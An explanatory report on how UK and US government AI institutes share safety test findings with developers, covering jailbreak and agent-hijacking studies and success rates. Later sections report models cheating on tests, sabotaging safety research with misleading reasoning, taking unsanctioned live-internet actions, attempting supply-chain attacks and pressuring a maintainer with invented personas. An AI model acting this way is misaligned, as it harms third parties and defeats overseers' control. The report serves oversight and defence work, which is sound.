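The UK's founding paper for AISI mentioned competition law as a limit on what companies tell each other, but that law affects a government institute much less. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Chapter I of the UK's Competition Act 1998 both target businesses that agree to restrict competition. If Lab A told Lab B the release date and price of its next model, Lab B might adjust its own plans, and the authorities could treat the exchange as part of an unlawful agreement. AISI and CAISI don't sell models and have no prices to coordinate. They can also warn Lab B without involving Lab A, in which case the two companies have not agreed on anything.

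AI companies could still break competition law if they gave an institute their prices or release dates expecting it to pass them to competitors. In a similar case in 2006, the Court of Appeal upheld a finding that the retailers Argos and Littlewoods had fixed toy prices through their supplier, Hasbro, which told each what the other intended to charge. An institute can avoid passing on such information by limiting its warnings to the flaw and how to fix it.

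Even direct contact between companies may carry less antitrust risk than their lawyers fear. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because the information is usually technical and sharing it is very different from exchanging prices. The same is true of information about a jailbreak. Competition law is therefore a weak reason for an institute to stay silent, much weaker than confidentiality.

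### A hypothetical warning to Lab B

Imagine CAISI tests an unreleased model from Lab A, using an attack program that CAISI's staff built earlier. NIST described a real program of this kind in March 2026. It uses an evolutionary process to generate many attacks and refine the most promising ones. Suppose the program gets past Lab A's safeguards in 60 of 100 attempts. Lab A has told CAISI in confidence how its safety filter works, and CAISI can see that the filter misses harmful requests spread over several messages. CAISI suggests a fix to Lab A and wants to warn Lab B.

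The consortium template would not apply to this test. If the real agreement used NIST's standard definition of proprietary information and the same six exceptions, each part of the warning would have to be assessed separately.

CAISI could almost certainly share its general technique, the program that generates the prompts. It had the program before Lab A provided the model, so the exception for information already in NIST's possession applies. It is less certain that CAISI could share the specific prompts. The program used the responses of Lab A's model to refine them, so Lab A could argue that CAISI developed them with reference to the lab's confidential model. CAISI could avoid that argument by giving Lab B the program, or a description of it, and letting Lab B generate its own prompts.

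The fact that the attack worked on Lab A's model is harder to classify. CAISI produced this result, not Lab A, so on a literal reading it isn't proprietary. But CAISI can't rely on the exception for independent development, because it could not have learned the result without the model. Lab A could also point to the Trade Secrets Act, which covers information from examinations, and might object that even the model's existence was secret. CAISI could say that the attack had worked on "a leading model", but there are so few leading developers that Lab B might guess whose model it was, especially if Lab A released a new one a few weeks later.

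The 60% success rate has the same uncertain status, and sharing it could do Lab A more commercial harm, because Lab B's sales staff could tell customers that a government test had broken a rival's safeguards more than half the time. Lab B doesn't need the number to test its own model, so CAISI has little reason to risk sharing it. A British judge applying the public-interest exception would probably also ask whether the competitor needed this detail to prevent harm.

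Lab A's filter design is the easiest part to decide. Lab A developed it privately and supplied it in confidence, so CAISI could not share it without written consent, unless Lab A had already published it or another exception applied. The answer would be less clear if CAISI had worked out the design by studying the model's refusals, because Lab A would not have supplied it directly, but CAISI would have used access that ordinary customers did not have.

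Whether CAISI could share a suggested fix with Lab B depends on who thought of it and how much it reveals. CAISI could probably tell Lab B to check whole conversations instead of single messages, since its own staff could give that general advice to anyone. It could not send Lab B a corrected copy of Lab A's filter. If Lab A's engineers devised a better fix after hearing about the problem, that fix would normally be Lab A's proprietary information too.

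Patent terms could delay or prevent Lab B's use of a fix, even one that CAISI invented. Under the general CRADA template, each side must tell the other about inventions from the project, and the recipient must keep them secret until someone applies for a patent or both sides decide not to. Lab A would also have an option to license CAISI's patentable inventions, possibly exclusively, so Lab B might hear about the fix but have no right to use it. The research statute lets the government require licences for others to meet health or safety needs, but only in exceptional circumstances. NIST's separate template for cybersecurity projects avoids this problem by putting all the partners' and NIST's inventions in the public domain. But it also has them exchange no proprietary information, a term that a frontier lab could hardly accept for an unreleased model.

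Without Lab A's consent, CAISI's safest message to Lab B would therefore contain only the general technique and general advice. It could tell Lab B to run the program on its own model and check for attacks spread over several messages, without mentioning Lab A or any test. Lab B could then measure how often the attack succeeded on its model, but it would not know how urgent the problem was until it had done so. CAISI would still have to make sure the technique was not classified.

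## Who normally receives a finding?

An institute normally reports a finding to the developer whose model it tested. The two institutes have also shared findings with each other, and CAISI can share them with other US agencies. The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which each published an account of their work with both institutes on 12 September 2025. Neither company mentioned an institute telling a competitor about a flaw.

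### ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes a project with each institute. CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and carries out tasks for a user. OpenAI gave CAISI's staff early access so they could learn how the system worked, and they later attacked the released version.

CAISI found two new security flaws that, under certain conditions, would have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI's staff first thought that other protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but then found that attackers could exploit them by combining them with a weakness specific to AI agents. The staff's demonstration attack worked about half the time.

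CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day, the only repair time in either company's account. After the fix, CAISI had less reason to keep the attack from other companies, because a leak could no longer do OpenAI's users much harm. But OpenAI dated the collaboration to July and didn't describe the flaws publicly until September, so a competitor whose agent had a similar weakness may have gone six weeks or more without hearing about it.

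AISI's project on the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 began in May 2025. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and internal guidance on what counts as misuse. AISI could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for dangerous requests. For some tests, OpenAI switched off individual protections so AISI could examine one part of the system at a time.

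The two teams met about once a week. AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked them again. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described universal jailbreaks against the monitoring system, and others described mistakes in the product's configuration that let harmful material through unnoticed. In response to some of the reports, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies or retrained its classifiers, the filters that detect harmful content. OpenAI did not explain what happened to the remaining reports or how long the fixes took.

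According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal jailbreak by then took sophisticated techniques and set off so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker. AISI had an advantage over such an attacker because OpenAI had turned off account bans for the tests and shown the institute how its defences worked.

### Anthropic's classifiers

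Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) discusses its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks. Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of the system and models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. Testers could see the classifiers' scores during an attack, which helped them refine it.

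Anthropic also gave them the design of its safeguards and a record of known vulnerabilities. The institutes would find it harder to share weaknesses that Anthropic disclosed than ones they discovered themselves.

The testers found several ways to get harmful requests past the classifiers, including universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses. In one case it redesigned the safeguards, because a patch would have stopped that jailbreak but not others like it. It was still using another recent jailbreak to improve its defences when it published the account. Anthropic did not say how long the repairs took or which institute had found which flaw, though it wrote that the teams had been in daily contact during critical phases.

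### What competitors could learn from the accounts

The institutes issued short statements about this work, and neither mentions warning a competitor. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives the work's purposes as helping governments understand AI's risks and helping leading developers secure their systems. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) links the work to CAISI's task of protecting the private sector from AI security risks. Both statements refer readers to the companies' posts for details.

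This silence is only weak evidence that the institutes warned nobody else. If a government had described OpenAI's flaws to Google, OpenAI might not have known, and it would have had little reason to tell its customers. The accounts also predate AISI's disclosure to two developers in February 2026. Outside reporting does not settle the matter either. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* relies largely on the two posts and wrongly attributes CAISI's first impression of the ChatGPT Agent flaws to OpenAI's engineers.

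The British government is reluctant even to confirm which models AISI tests. In January 2026 an MP asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

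The posts gave competitors some useful information. A company building its own agent could learn from OpenAI's post that two flaws which look harmless separately may be dangerous when an attacker combines them with an attack on the AI itself. It could then have its security engineers and AI researchers test the product together. Anthropic's post listed five areas of weakness, so a competitor could check its own filters for similar gaps.

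But neither company published the attack prompts or code, or enough detail about the fixes for anyone to copy them. A competitor would have had to rediscover the attacks before testing its defences against them.

A competitor might also benefit without being warned. Both institutes worked with both companies during the same period, so AISI could have taken an idea that worked against OpenAI's safeguards and tried it on Anthropic's. If it succeeded, AISI could have reported it to Anthropic as a finding about Anthropic's own model, without mentioning OpenAI. Neither company described this happening. It would also work less well for some attacks, since Anthropic wrote that testers had tailored some attacks to its particular defences. And it could help only companies that let the institutes test their models, probably not until the next round of tests.

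OpenAI argued that hands-on testing helps governments develop best practices for the whole industry. An institute could include general advice based on a finding in such guidance without identifying the company whose flaw prompted it, but a competitor might have been exposed for months by then.

### Sharing between the two institutes

In April 2024, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and UK technology secretary Michelle Donelan signed a memorandum of understanding, effective immediately, agreeing that their countries' institutes would work together. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* says that the countries would share technical research and "vital information about the capabilities and risks" of AI models. They also planned to exchange staff and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. The AI Security Institute wrote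 in its summary that the two institutes had also agreed to share access to models.

AISI soon passed findings to its American partner. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, a safety document, reports that AISI tested a near-final version of the model before its release in June 2024, then shared the results with the US institute under the memorandum. Anthropic did not specify which results AISI had shared or whether AISI had asked permission. But it reported the transfer without complaint when it launched the model, so it probably had no objection.

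Anthropic announced its own agreement with the US institute in August, about two months after that institute had received findings about Anthropic's model through the UK's AISI. This shows that findings can be shared beyond the institute and the company that arranged a test, but not that AISI could have sent the same results to OpenAI. A company may trust an allied government with information that it would never give a competitor. *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* (Hersey, 2024) reports that AISI planned to publish only a portion of its results later, so the public would receive less than the US institute did.

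That autumn the institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined its biological, cyber and software development abilities and its safeguards, and gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on 22 October. They published a report on 19 November, so competitors had to wait at least four weeks longer than Anthropic. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* also shows that AISI chose not to publish its findings on the model's biological abilities. It is unclear whether the US institute saw them.

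Both institutes could usually get around the safeguards they tested. They added that earlier research had found the same weakness in other AI systems, which amounted to a mild public warning to other developers. The US institute used only jailbreaks that were already public, so any developer could have run a similar test. AISI also used some it had developed privately, which the published summary does not describe.

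The joint report compared Anthropic's upgraded Claude with its earlier version and with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. On 40 public cybersecurity challenges, for instance, the upgraded Claude solved 32.5%, and the best of the other models solved 35%. If Anthropic received these comparisons with the rest of the findings in October, it saw government test results on a competitor's models before the public did. But OpenAI had already released both models, and Anthropic could not have learned of any particular flaw from an overall score.

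The institutes have continued to test models together. NIST described the work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 as a partnership with AISI. In 2026 the institutes assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. AISI's website lists this assessment above a post from 23 July, which suggests that it was published after officials told CAISI to stop publishing its own assessments. If so, the joint project let other developers read a finding that CAISI might not have published alone. Publishing a joint finding would be harder if a company had shared the model in confidence.

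The newer US-UK memorandum on technology, signed on 18 September 2025, is less specific about findings. The text published by the White House calls for the institutes to develop best practices for measurement and standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange staff. The passage on the institutes does not mention sharing test results or access to models. The memorandum is not legally binding and was to take effect only alongside substantive progress on a separate economic deal. It is unclear whether that condition was met. But the two governments wrote that they did not intend to change their existing agreements, so the 2024 memorandum should still have applied.

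In a written statement to Parliament in February 2025, the British government also promised to share AISI's research with "our allies", which it presented as a contribution to shared security (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). The promise did not extend to AI companies.

### Other US agencies

CAISI can share findings within the US government through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the institute set up in November 2024 and chairs. The original members came from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health, among others. They bring expertise that CAISI may lack, such as knowledge of nuclear weapons, and some need the findings for their own work.

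Members can learn of a finding very early if their agencies' evaluators take part in a test. Confidentiality also restricts sharing with them less than sharing with a competing lab, since under a clause like the one in NIST's consortium template, CAISI could still tell another agency.

That agency might then be able to help other developers. CISA, the cybersecurity agency in the homeland security department, regularly warns companies about software flaws. If CAISI told it about a flaw in a program that several AI companies use, CISA could coordinate a fix. The public records found don't show the taskforce doing this with a finding from a model test, or which findings its members have received.

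Before President Trump signed the June 2026 order on cyber tests, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director briefed leading AI companies on a plan to let intelligence and other agencies review advanced models before release. The Information reported the briefing, and Reuters relayed it in teiss' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review*. If several agencies can test a model themselves, CAISI has less control over who learns of the model's weaknesses and how they use that information.

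The White House may be an increasingly important recipient now that officials have asked CAISI's staff to report to one of its offices. Some critics fear that political officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report published by Independent en Español. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

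### The request to test in America first

In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models until US authorities had tested them, which would have let US agencies test the models before AISI. Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that the administration wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners received them. The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

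A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond. Publicly, the British government neither confirmed nor denied the request, and said AISI was still working closely with the US government and both companies.

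It is less certain that the request explains why Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI earlier that month. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says it does, but Anthropic's stated reason was that it had made the model available only to a set of American organisations. Earlier in the year, the US government had blocked the company from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, so Anthropic may have been cautious even without a specific request. ITPro reported that AISI's director told MPs that nobody outside the US had access to the model, and that AISI still had "long-standing arrangements" with major developers.

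The White House soon changed its position. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan confirmed the change in a speech the next day. The Telegraph credited his lobbying. Narayan said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives reach a breakthrough, according to NDTV Profit. AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, which suggests that the change took effect, at least for OpenAI.

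US agencies may still have a model for several weeks before AISI does, even if AISI also tests it before its public release. That would give the agencies time to protect their own systems, but it would leave AISI less time to find flaws and the developer less time to fix them before the launch.

The request concerned access to models, and the news reports do not mention any change in how the institutes share findings. But if the White House did not want AISI to see a model, it probably would not have wanted CAISI to send AISI details of the model's weaknesses. In 2024 the US institute learned about Claude 3.5 Sonnet from AISI, which had tested it first. If the request had stayed in force, AISI would have had to rely on CAISI for early findings or wait to test the models itself.

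Other developers could also have missed out on findings, because AISI can't warn anyone about a flaw in a model it hasn't tested and CAISI was no longer publishing its assessments. AISI could still have tested the released version, but perhaps without the safeguard prototypes and internal data that had helped it find flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems.

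## What has the UK institute told labs other than the one it tested?

AISI has told other developers about its findings mainly by publishing them. In February 2026 it gave two competing companies advance notice of the same attack, but it had tested both companies' systems. We found no record of AISI privately warning a developer about a flaw it had seen only in a competitor's model. Its public reports have become more useful to other developers since 2024, because AISI now names more of the models and publishes more of its test materials.

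### The February 2026 disclosure

On 17 February 2026 AISI announced that one automated method had defeated the filters protecting both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. According to AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, it had shared the results with both companies before publishing them. Both had developed specific countermeasures, and AISI was still helping them build and test their defences.

AISI called this part of its "responsible disclosure process", another name for coordinated disclosure. It did not say how much notice it gave the two companies or whether it told them at the same time. At least one probably had several weeks' notice, because a researcher at "a leading company" took that long to reproduce the attack, even with AISI's help.

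Anthropic also confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had beaten its filter under similar conditions, and OpenAI confirmed something similar about its own filter. The companies could hardly have judged this without learning a good deal about the method, so they probably received more detail than the public did.

AISI withheld the code, the text of the attacks and some details of the method from the public to make the attacks harder to copy. It published the success rates, the cost of the attacks and advice to look for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each request alone. Google or xAI could follow that advice as soon as AISI published it, but to test their own filters against the attack, they would first have to rebuild it from a partial description.

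It is doubtful whether this was a private warning. AISI had attacked both companies' systems, so each company heard about a weakness in its own product, as a tested developer normally does. A finding would have passed from one lab to the other only if AISI had told Anthropic that the method also worked on OpenAI's filter, or told OpenAI that it worked on Anthropic's. AISI may have done so, since it wrote that it had shared "these results" with both companies, and the results covered both systems. But it could equally have sent each company only the results for its own system.

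AISI named no other developer as having had advance notice, but the unnamed "leading company" could have been one. If it was Google DeepMind, for example, AISI helped a third developer reproduce an attack on its competitors' safeguards before the public knew of it. That would be the clearest private warning on record. The company was more likely Anthropic or OpenAI, because both were building defences against the attack and had an obvious reason to reproduce it. The titles and summaries in AISI's list of posts by its Red Team, which attacks safeguards, do not settle the question, and none up to late November 2026 mentions a follow-up with other developers.

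Those other developers may have needed the warning just as much. AISI described the two filters as among the strongest in use, and its staff had found jailbreaks for every model they had tested. Confidentiality law was probably not the main obstacle to warning them, since AISI's staff had invented the method and could have described it without revealing how either company's filter worked.

### Reports without model names

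AISI published its first technical results on 20 May 2024, three months after announcing that it had begun testing models before their release. The results covered the cyber, chemical and biological abilities of five leading models, their ability to act as agents, and how well their safeguards held up. AISI did not name the models, which probably made it easier for the companies to accept publication.

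The anonymity also made the results less useful to competitors. A developer that read about a weak safeguard could not tell which company it belonged to, and so could not compare that company's published design with its own or ask how the company had fixed the problem.

AISI took a similar approach in its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, which drew on two years of tests. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, safeguards varied widely in quality between the systems tested, but the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive model generations.

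A developer could compare its own models against these figures. If outside testers could break its newest model in ten minutes, it would know that at least one competitor was doing much better, but not which one or what that company had done differently.

### Reports that name the models

AISI and its American counterpart had already named models in their joint tests of late 2024, including OpenAI's o1. On 26 November 2025 AISI published alignment tests of three Claude models, which examined whether the models reliably act as their developers intend. One was a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, so AISI could publish at least some findings from a model that Anthropic had shared privately. Anthropic presumably consented, but AISI's summary does not mention this.

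The April 2026 update covered tests of whether recent models would sabotage AI safety research. The only figures found come from a secondary source, *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* on the digest site Clauday, so they need some caution. Claude Mythos Preview reportedly committed sabotage in 7% of the tests where it continued work already under way, compared with 0 to 4% for the other models. In most of those cases, its written reasoning did not match what it did. That would matter to any developer that relies on reading a model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour.

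AISI has sometimes pointed out that its findings apply beyond the model it tested. After testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, it observed that recent gains in hacking ability were not limited to one family of models, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. Other developers could take this as a hint that their next models might do the same.

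AISI still withholds some models' names. On 21 July 2026 it published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of models breaking the rules of a test to get the answer. Every model AISI examined had tried to cheat at least some of the time, and it named several from OpenAI and Anthropic. But it did not name the model in the most striking case. AISI had accidentally given that model an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to break into AISI's testing systems. AISI did not explain why it withheld this name when it had published others.

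Developers could learn from the case without knowing the name, by checking whether their own tests contained impossible tasks and whether the models taking them could reach the internet. AISI reported that it had further secured its systems, but four days after it published the study, agents in another of its tests began acting against real people online.

### The July 2026 incident

AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm.

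AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. Before publishing its account on 4 August, AISI notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and alert the users they had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties. It wrote that it was working closely with Anthropic and OpenAI but did not say when it had first told either company, so it is unclear whether OpenAI heard about Mythos 5's behaviour before the public did.

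Other developers could read about the behaviour a week after AISI discovered it, whereas in 2025 OpenAI's competitors may have waited six weeks or more to learn of the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. AISI had reason to hurry because the agents had acted in public, its own mistakes had contributed, and it could describe what the agents did without giving attackers a working jailbreak.

AISI's account was also fairly detailed. It published a 35-page technical report with five possible contributing factors, according to the legal news service Out-Law. For example, AISI had left internet access open and had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. In some runs it had set up the task incorrectly, which led the agents to believe they could not solve it the intended way. AISI addressed its lessons to "other evaluators" as well as its own staff. A developer running similar tests could immediately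 check its own setup against AISI's list.

AISI withheld the names of the other five models, which took none of the 19 actions. This result would have given their developers little reassurance even if they had known it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. The five unnamed models had only 44 runs between them, too few to show that any one of them was safe.

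On 23 October, AISI (2026) and Anthropic published separate analyses of Mythos 5's behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's part of the work. The two organisations had agreed that a few researchers at each could study the full transcripts and a larger group could read copies with sensitive information removed. AISI was also giving the transcripts to METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, for a separate review. AISI did not mention giving them to OpenAI or any other developer.

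AISI and Anthropic also discussed their findings during the investigation. AISI was testing OpenAI's models for the same report, so Anthropic might have seen some results about a competitor early. But AISI had already published most of what it knew about those models a month earlier.

### Testing OpenAI's model for the same behaviour

After the July incident, AISI built a test to see whether other models would behave as Mythos 5 had. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which was based on that incident and others that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed. A supply-chain attack hides malicious code in software that the real target relies on. The researchers gave models a hard hacking challenge in a simulated environment, where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed accidental. They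 recorded whether the models attacked software projects outside the challenge.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried an attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity. GPT-6 Astra also often identified its surroundings as possibly simulated, so it might behave differently in the real world.

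OpenAI learned of the problem before other developers did. AISI tested the model before its release, and OpenAI included early results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document published on 3 September. AISI then made the simulation more realistic and published its own report on 28 September, so competitors got AISI's full account more than three weeks after the system card.

In this case AISI used what it had learned from one company's model to find a similar problem in another's. OpenAI learned more than it would have from a private warning, because AISI had measured how often OpenAI's own models misbehaved. AISI also didn't need to keep the Mythos 5 incident confidential, since it had published it a month before the system card came out.

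In October, Järviniemi and colleagues reported results from this test for eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in at most 1%. The researchers concluded that such attempts were frequent "across multiple models and model providers". Their report amounted to a public warning to the rest of the industry, although all eight models came from two companies.

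The results are less helpful to a developer trying to fix the problem. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to suspect that AISI was testing their alignment. The researchers could not tell whether Anthropic had improved the models' behaviour or the models had become better at spotting the test, so a competitor that copied Anthropic's training methods might gain nothing.

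### What a competitor can use

A developer can do little with an anonymised trend except compare itself with the rest of the industry. A company might spend more on safeguards after learning that universal jailbreaks now take hours, but the finding would not help it decide which safeguards to improve.

When a published result names the model, engineers at other labs can try the released version, read its safety documents and look for features it shares with their own models. After AISI published its figures for GPT-6 Astra, for instance, Google could have checked whether its own models attacked outsiders in similar tests. But engineers can't tell from a percentage alone why a model misbehaved. Naming a model may also bring its developer bad publicity, which could make the developer less willing to share its next model.

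Detailed technical papers are the most useful to competitors. Souly and colleagues published five of their 100 scenarios, including the exact instructions and the tools available to the model. Another developer could adapt these to its own models using Petri, the publicly available testing program that AISI based its simulation on. Its results might differ from AISI's because AISI modified Petri and did not publish the other 95 scenarios.

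The paper also describes a partial remedy. In the ten scenarios that most often provoked bad behaviour, the researchers added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." GPT-6 Astra then carried out the most severe kind of attack in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50. A developer could add the same sentence to its own tests within minutes, though it would still need other protections.

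In those ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. With no human watching, it always received a standard automatic reply telling it to go on and use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. Many testers use similar replies and could change the wording so that a model cannot mistake it for permission.

AISI could publish this much because a sentence that makes a model behave better is of little use to an attacker, unlike the material it withheld in February.

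When AISI finds a dangerous capability, the public advice that follows may not be aimed at competing labs. After AISI reported in December that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into the institute's hardest simulated network, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to Help Net Security.

### What officials have said about private warnings

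In the statements found, ministers and AISI staff do not directly address whether AISI warns one company about another's model. When AISI published its trends report, Narayan, the AI minister, said that the government was working directly with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". This fits the usual practice of reporting a flaw to the company whose model has it. He also said that AISI's work would "raise standards across the sector", which could include private warnings but could equally mean published research and general advice. OpenAI made a similar claim about its joint work with the institutes in 2025.

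AISI's staff have mostly talked about helping other developers by publishing. In February they wrote that they hoped their public account would inform everyone who builds, deploys or tests AI systems. In August they said they were disclosing the July incident openly "so others can learn from our experience". These statements suggest that AISI sees publication as the normal way to reach companies it has not tested, though they don't rule out private warnings.

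AISI can also pass on lessons less formally. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the internal monitoring systems of several AI companies, and it may have discussed some of them with those companies first. In 2024 it invited AI companies and researchers to a closed conference on safety frameworks, the companies' own policies for managing severe risks. Its staff could mention a general weakness there without naming a model, and outsiders would probably never hear of it.

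## What has the US centre told labs other than the one it tested?

CAISI has also reached other developers mainly by publishing, and no record found shows it privately warning one company about a flaw in another's model. Before June 2026 it published two studies that any developer could learn from, both on attacks against AI agents. It also published reports on Chinese models, which were more useful to customers than to competing labs. Administration officials then told it to stop publishing its assessments, and by November it had not resumed.

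### Hijacked agents

CAISI published the study most useful to other developers on 17 January 2025, when the centre was still called the US AI Safety Institute. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that attackers can hide instructions in the emails, files and websites an AI agent reads while it works, and hijack the agent if it follows them. Most current agents receive their developer's instructions and outside data as a single input, so the problem is not limited to one company.

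The centre tested agents running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released about three months earlier. It used AgentDojo, a public test from the university ETH Zurich, in which an agent does routine jobs in simulated settings such as an office or a bank and comes across data containing an attack. The strongest known attack worked only 11% of the time.

Staff then worked with AISI's testers to write new attacks for this particular model. They developed the attacks on some of the simulated office jobs and tested them on others they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about where an agent was working.

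Repeating attacks also made them more likely to succeed. The centre picked five things an attacker might want, from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. Attacks achieved these goals 57% of the time on average with one attempt and 80% with 25 attempts, so a developer that tried each attack only once would underestimate the danger.

The centre gave other developers a named weakness, some general lessons and a test they could run. It released its improved version of AgentDojo for anyone to download, with added tasks in which attackers try to run programs on the user's computer, steal files in bulk or send personalised phishing emails. Google could have tried these tasks on its own agents that week. But the centre did not say in its post whether the download also included the new attacks. If it didn't, Google would have had to write its own, though the centre advised testers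 to tailor attacks to each model anyway.

The centre did not say whether it had told Anthropic first. It needed the company's permission less than it would have for an unreleased model, because outsiders could already use this one. Anthropic continued the partnership after the centre published the weakness, giving the centre early versions of its classifiers later that year.

In January 2026 NIST used the hijacking research to draw the industry's attention to the problem, citing it in a public request for information about securing agents (Federal Register, 2026). The request mentioned some defences that organisations had begun to use, such as giving an agent only the access it needs for its job. This general advice is useful, but it came a year after the original study.

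### Attacks that work on several companies' models

At about the same time, CAISI helped analyse a much larger experiment, a public competition run by the AI security company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and succeeded against every model at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Some models were far harder to hijack than others, and more capable models were not always more secure.

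The researchers then tested whether attacks that had worked on one model also worked on the others. Some families of attack worked across many models and situations, possibly because the models share a weakness in how they follow instructions. Attacks that had beaten the more secure models were especially likely to work on the less secure ones, but the reverse was not true.

This is some of the best evidence that private warnings would be useful, at least for hijacking. If CAISI finds an attack that beats the most secure model on the market, it has good reason to think weaker models are exposed too. An attack that beats a weak model is much weaker evidence about the strong ones. So the company with the best defences may benefit least from shared findings, even though findings about its own model would help its competitors most. That could make it reluctant to let CAISI pass them on. Ordinary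 software flaws probably don't follow this pattern, because whether a flaw affects another company depends on whether that company runs the same code.

The competition is also the closest CAISI is known to have come to helping labs learn from attacks on each other's models. CAISI carried out the research with AISI, Gray Swan and "several frontier AI labs", which it did not name in its post. CAISI wrote that it would receive the competition data, including the participants' attack strategies, but did not say whether the labs would too. If they did, each lab could have tested its own model against attacks that had already worked on a competitor's.

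Confidentiality would have been a smaller obstacle in the competition than in CAISI's own tests, because members of the public found the attacks without the inside knowledge of safeguards that companies give government testers. But the competition could not have shown how an unreleased model behaves with its safeguards switched off.

### The reports on Chinese models

CAISI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had a different purpose. The first, released on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, or standardised tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. With a common jailbreak, that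 model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

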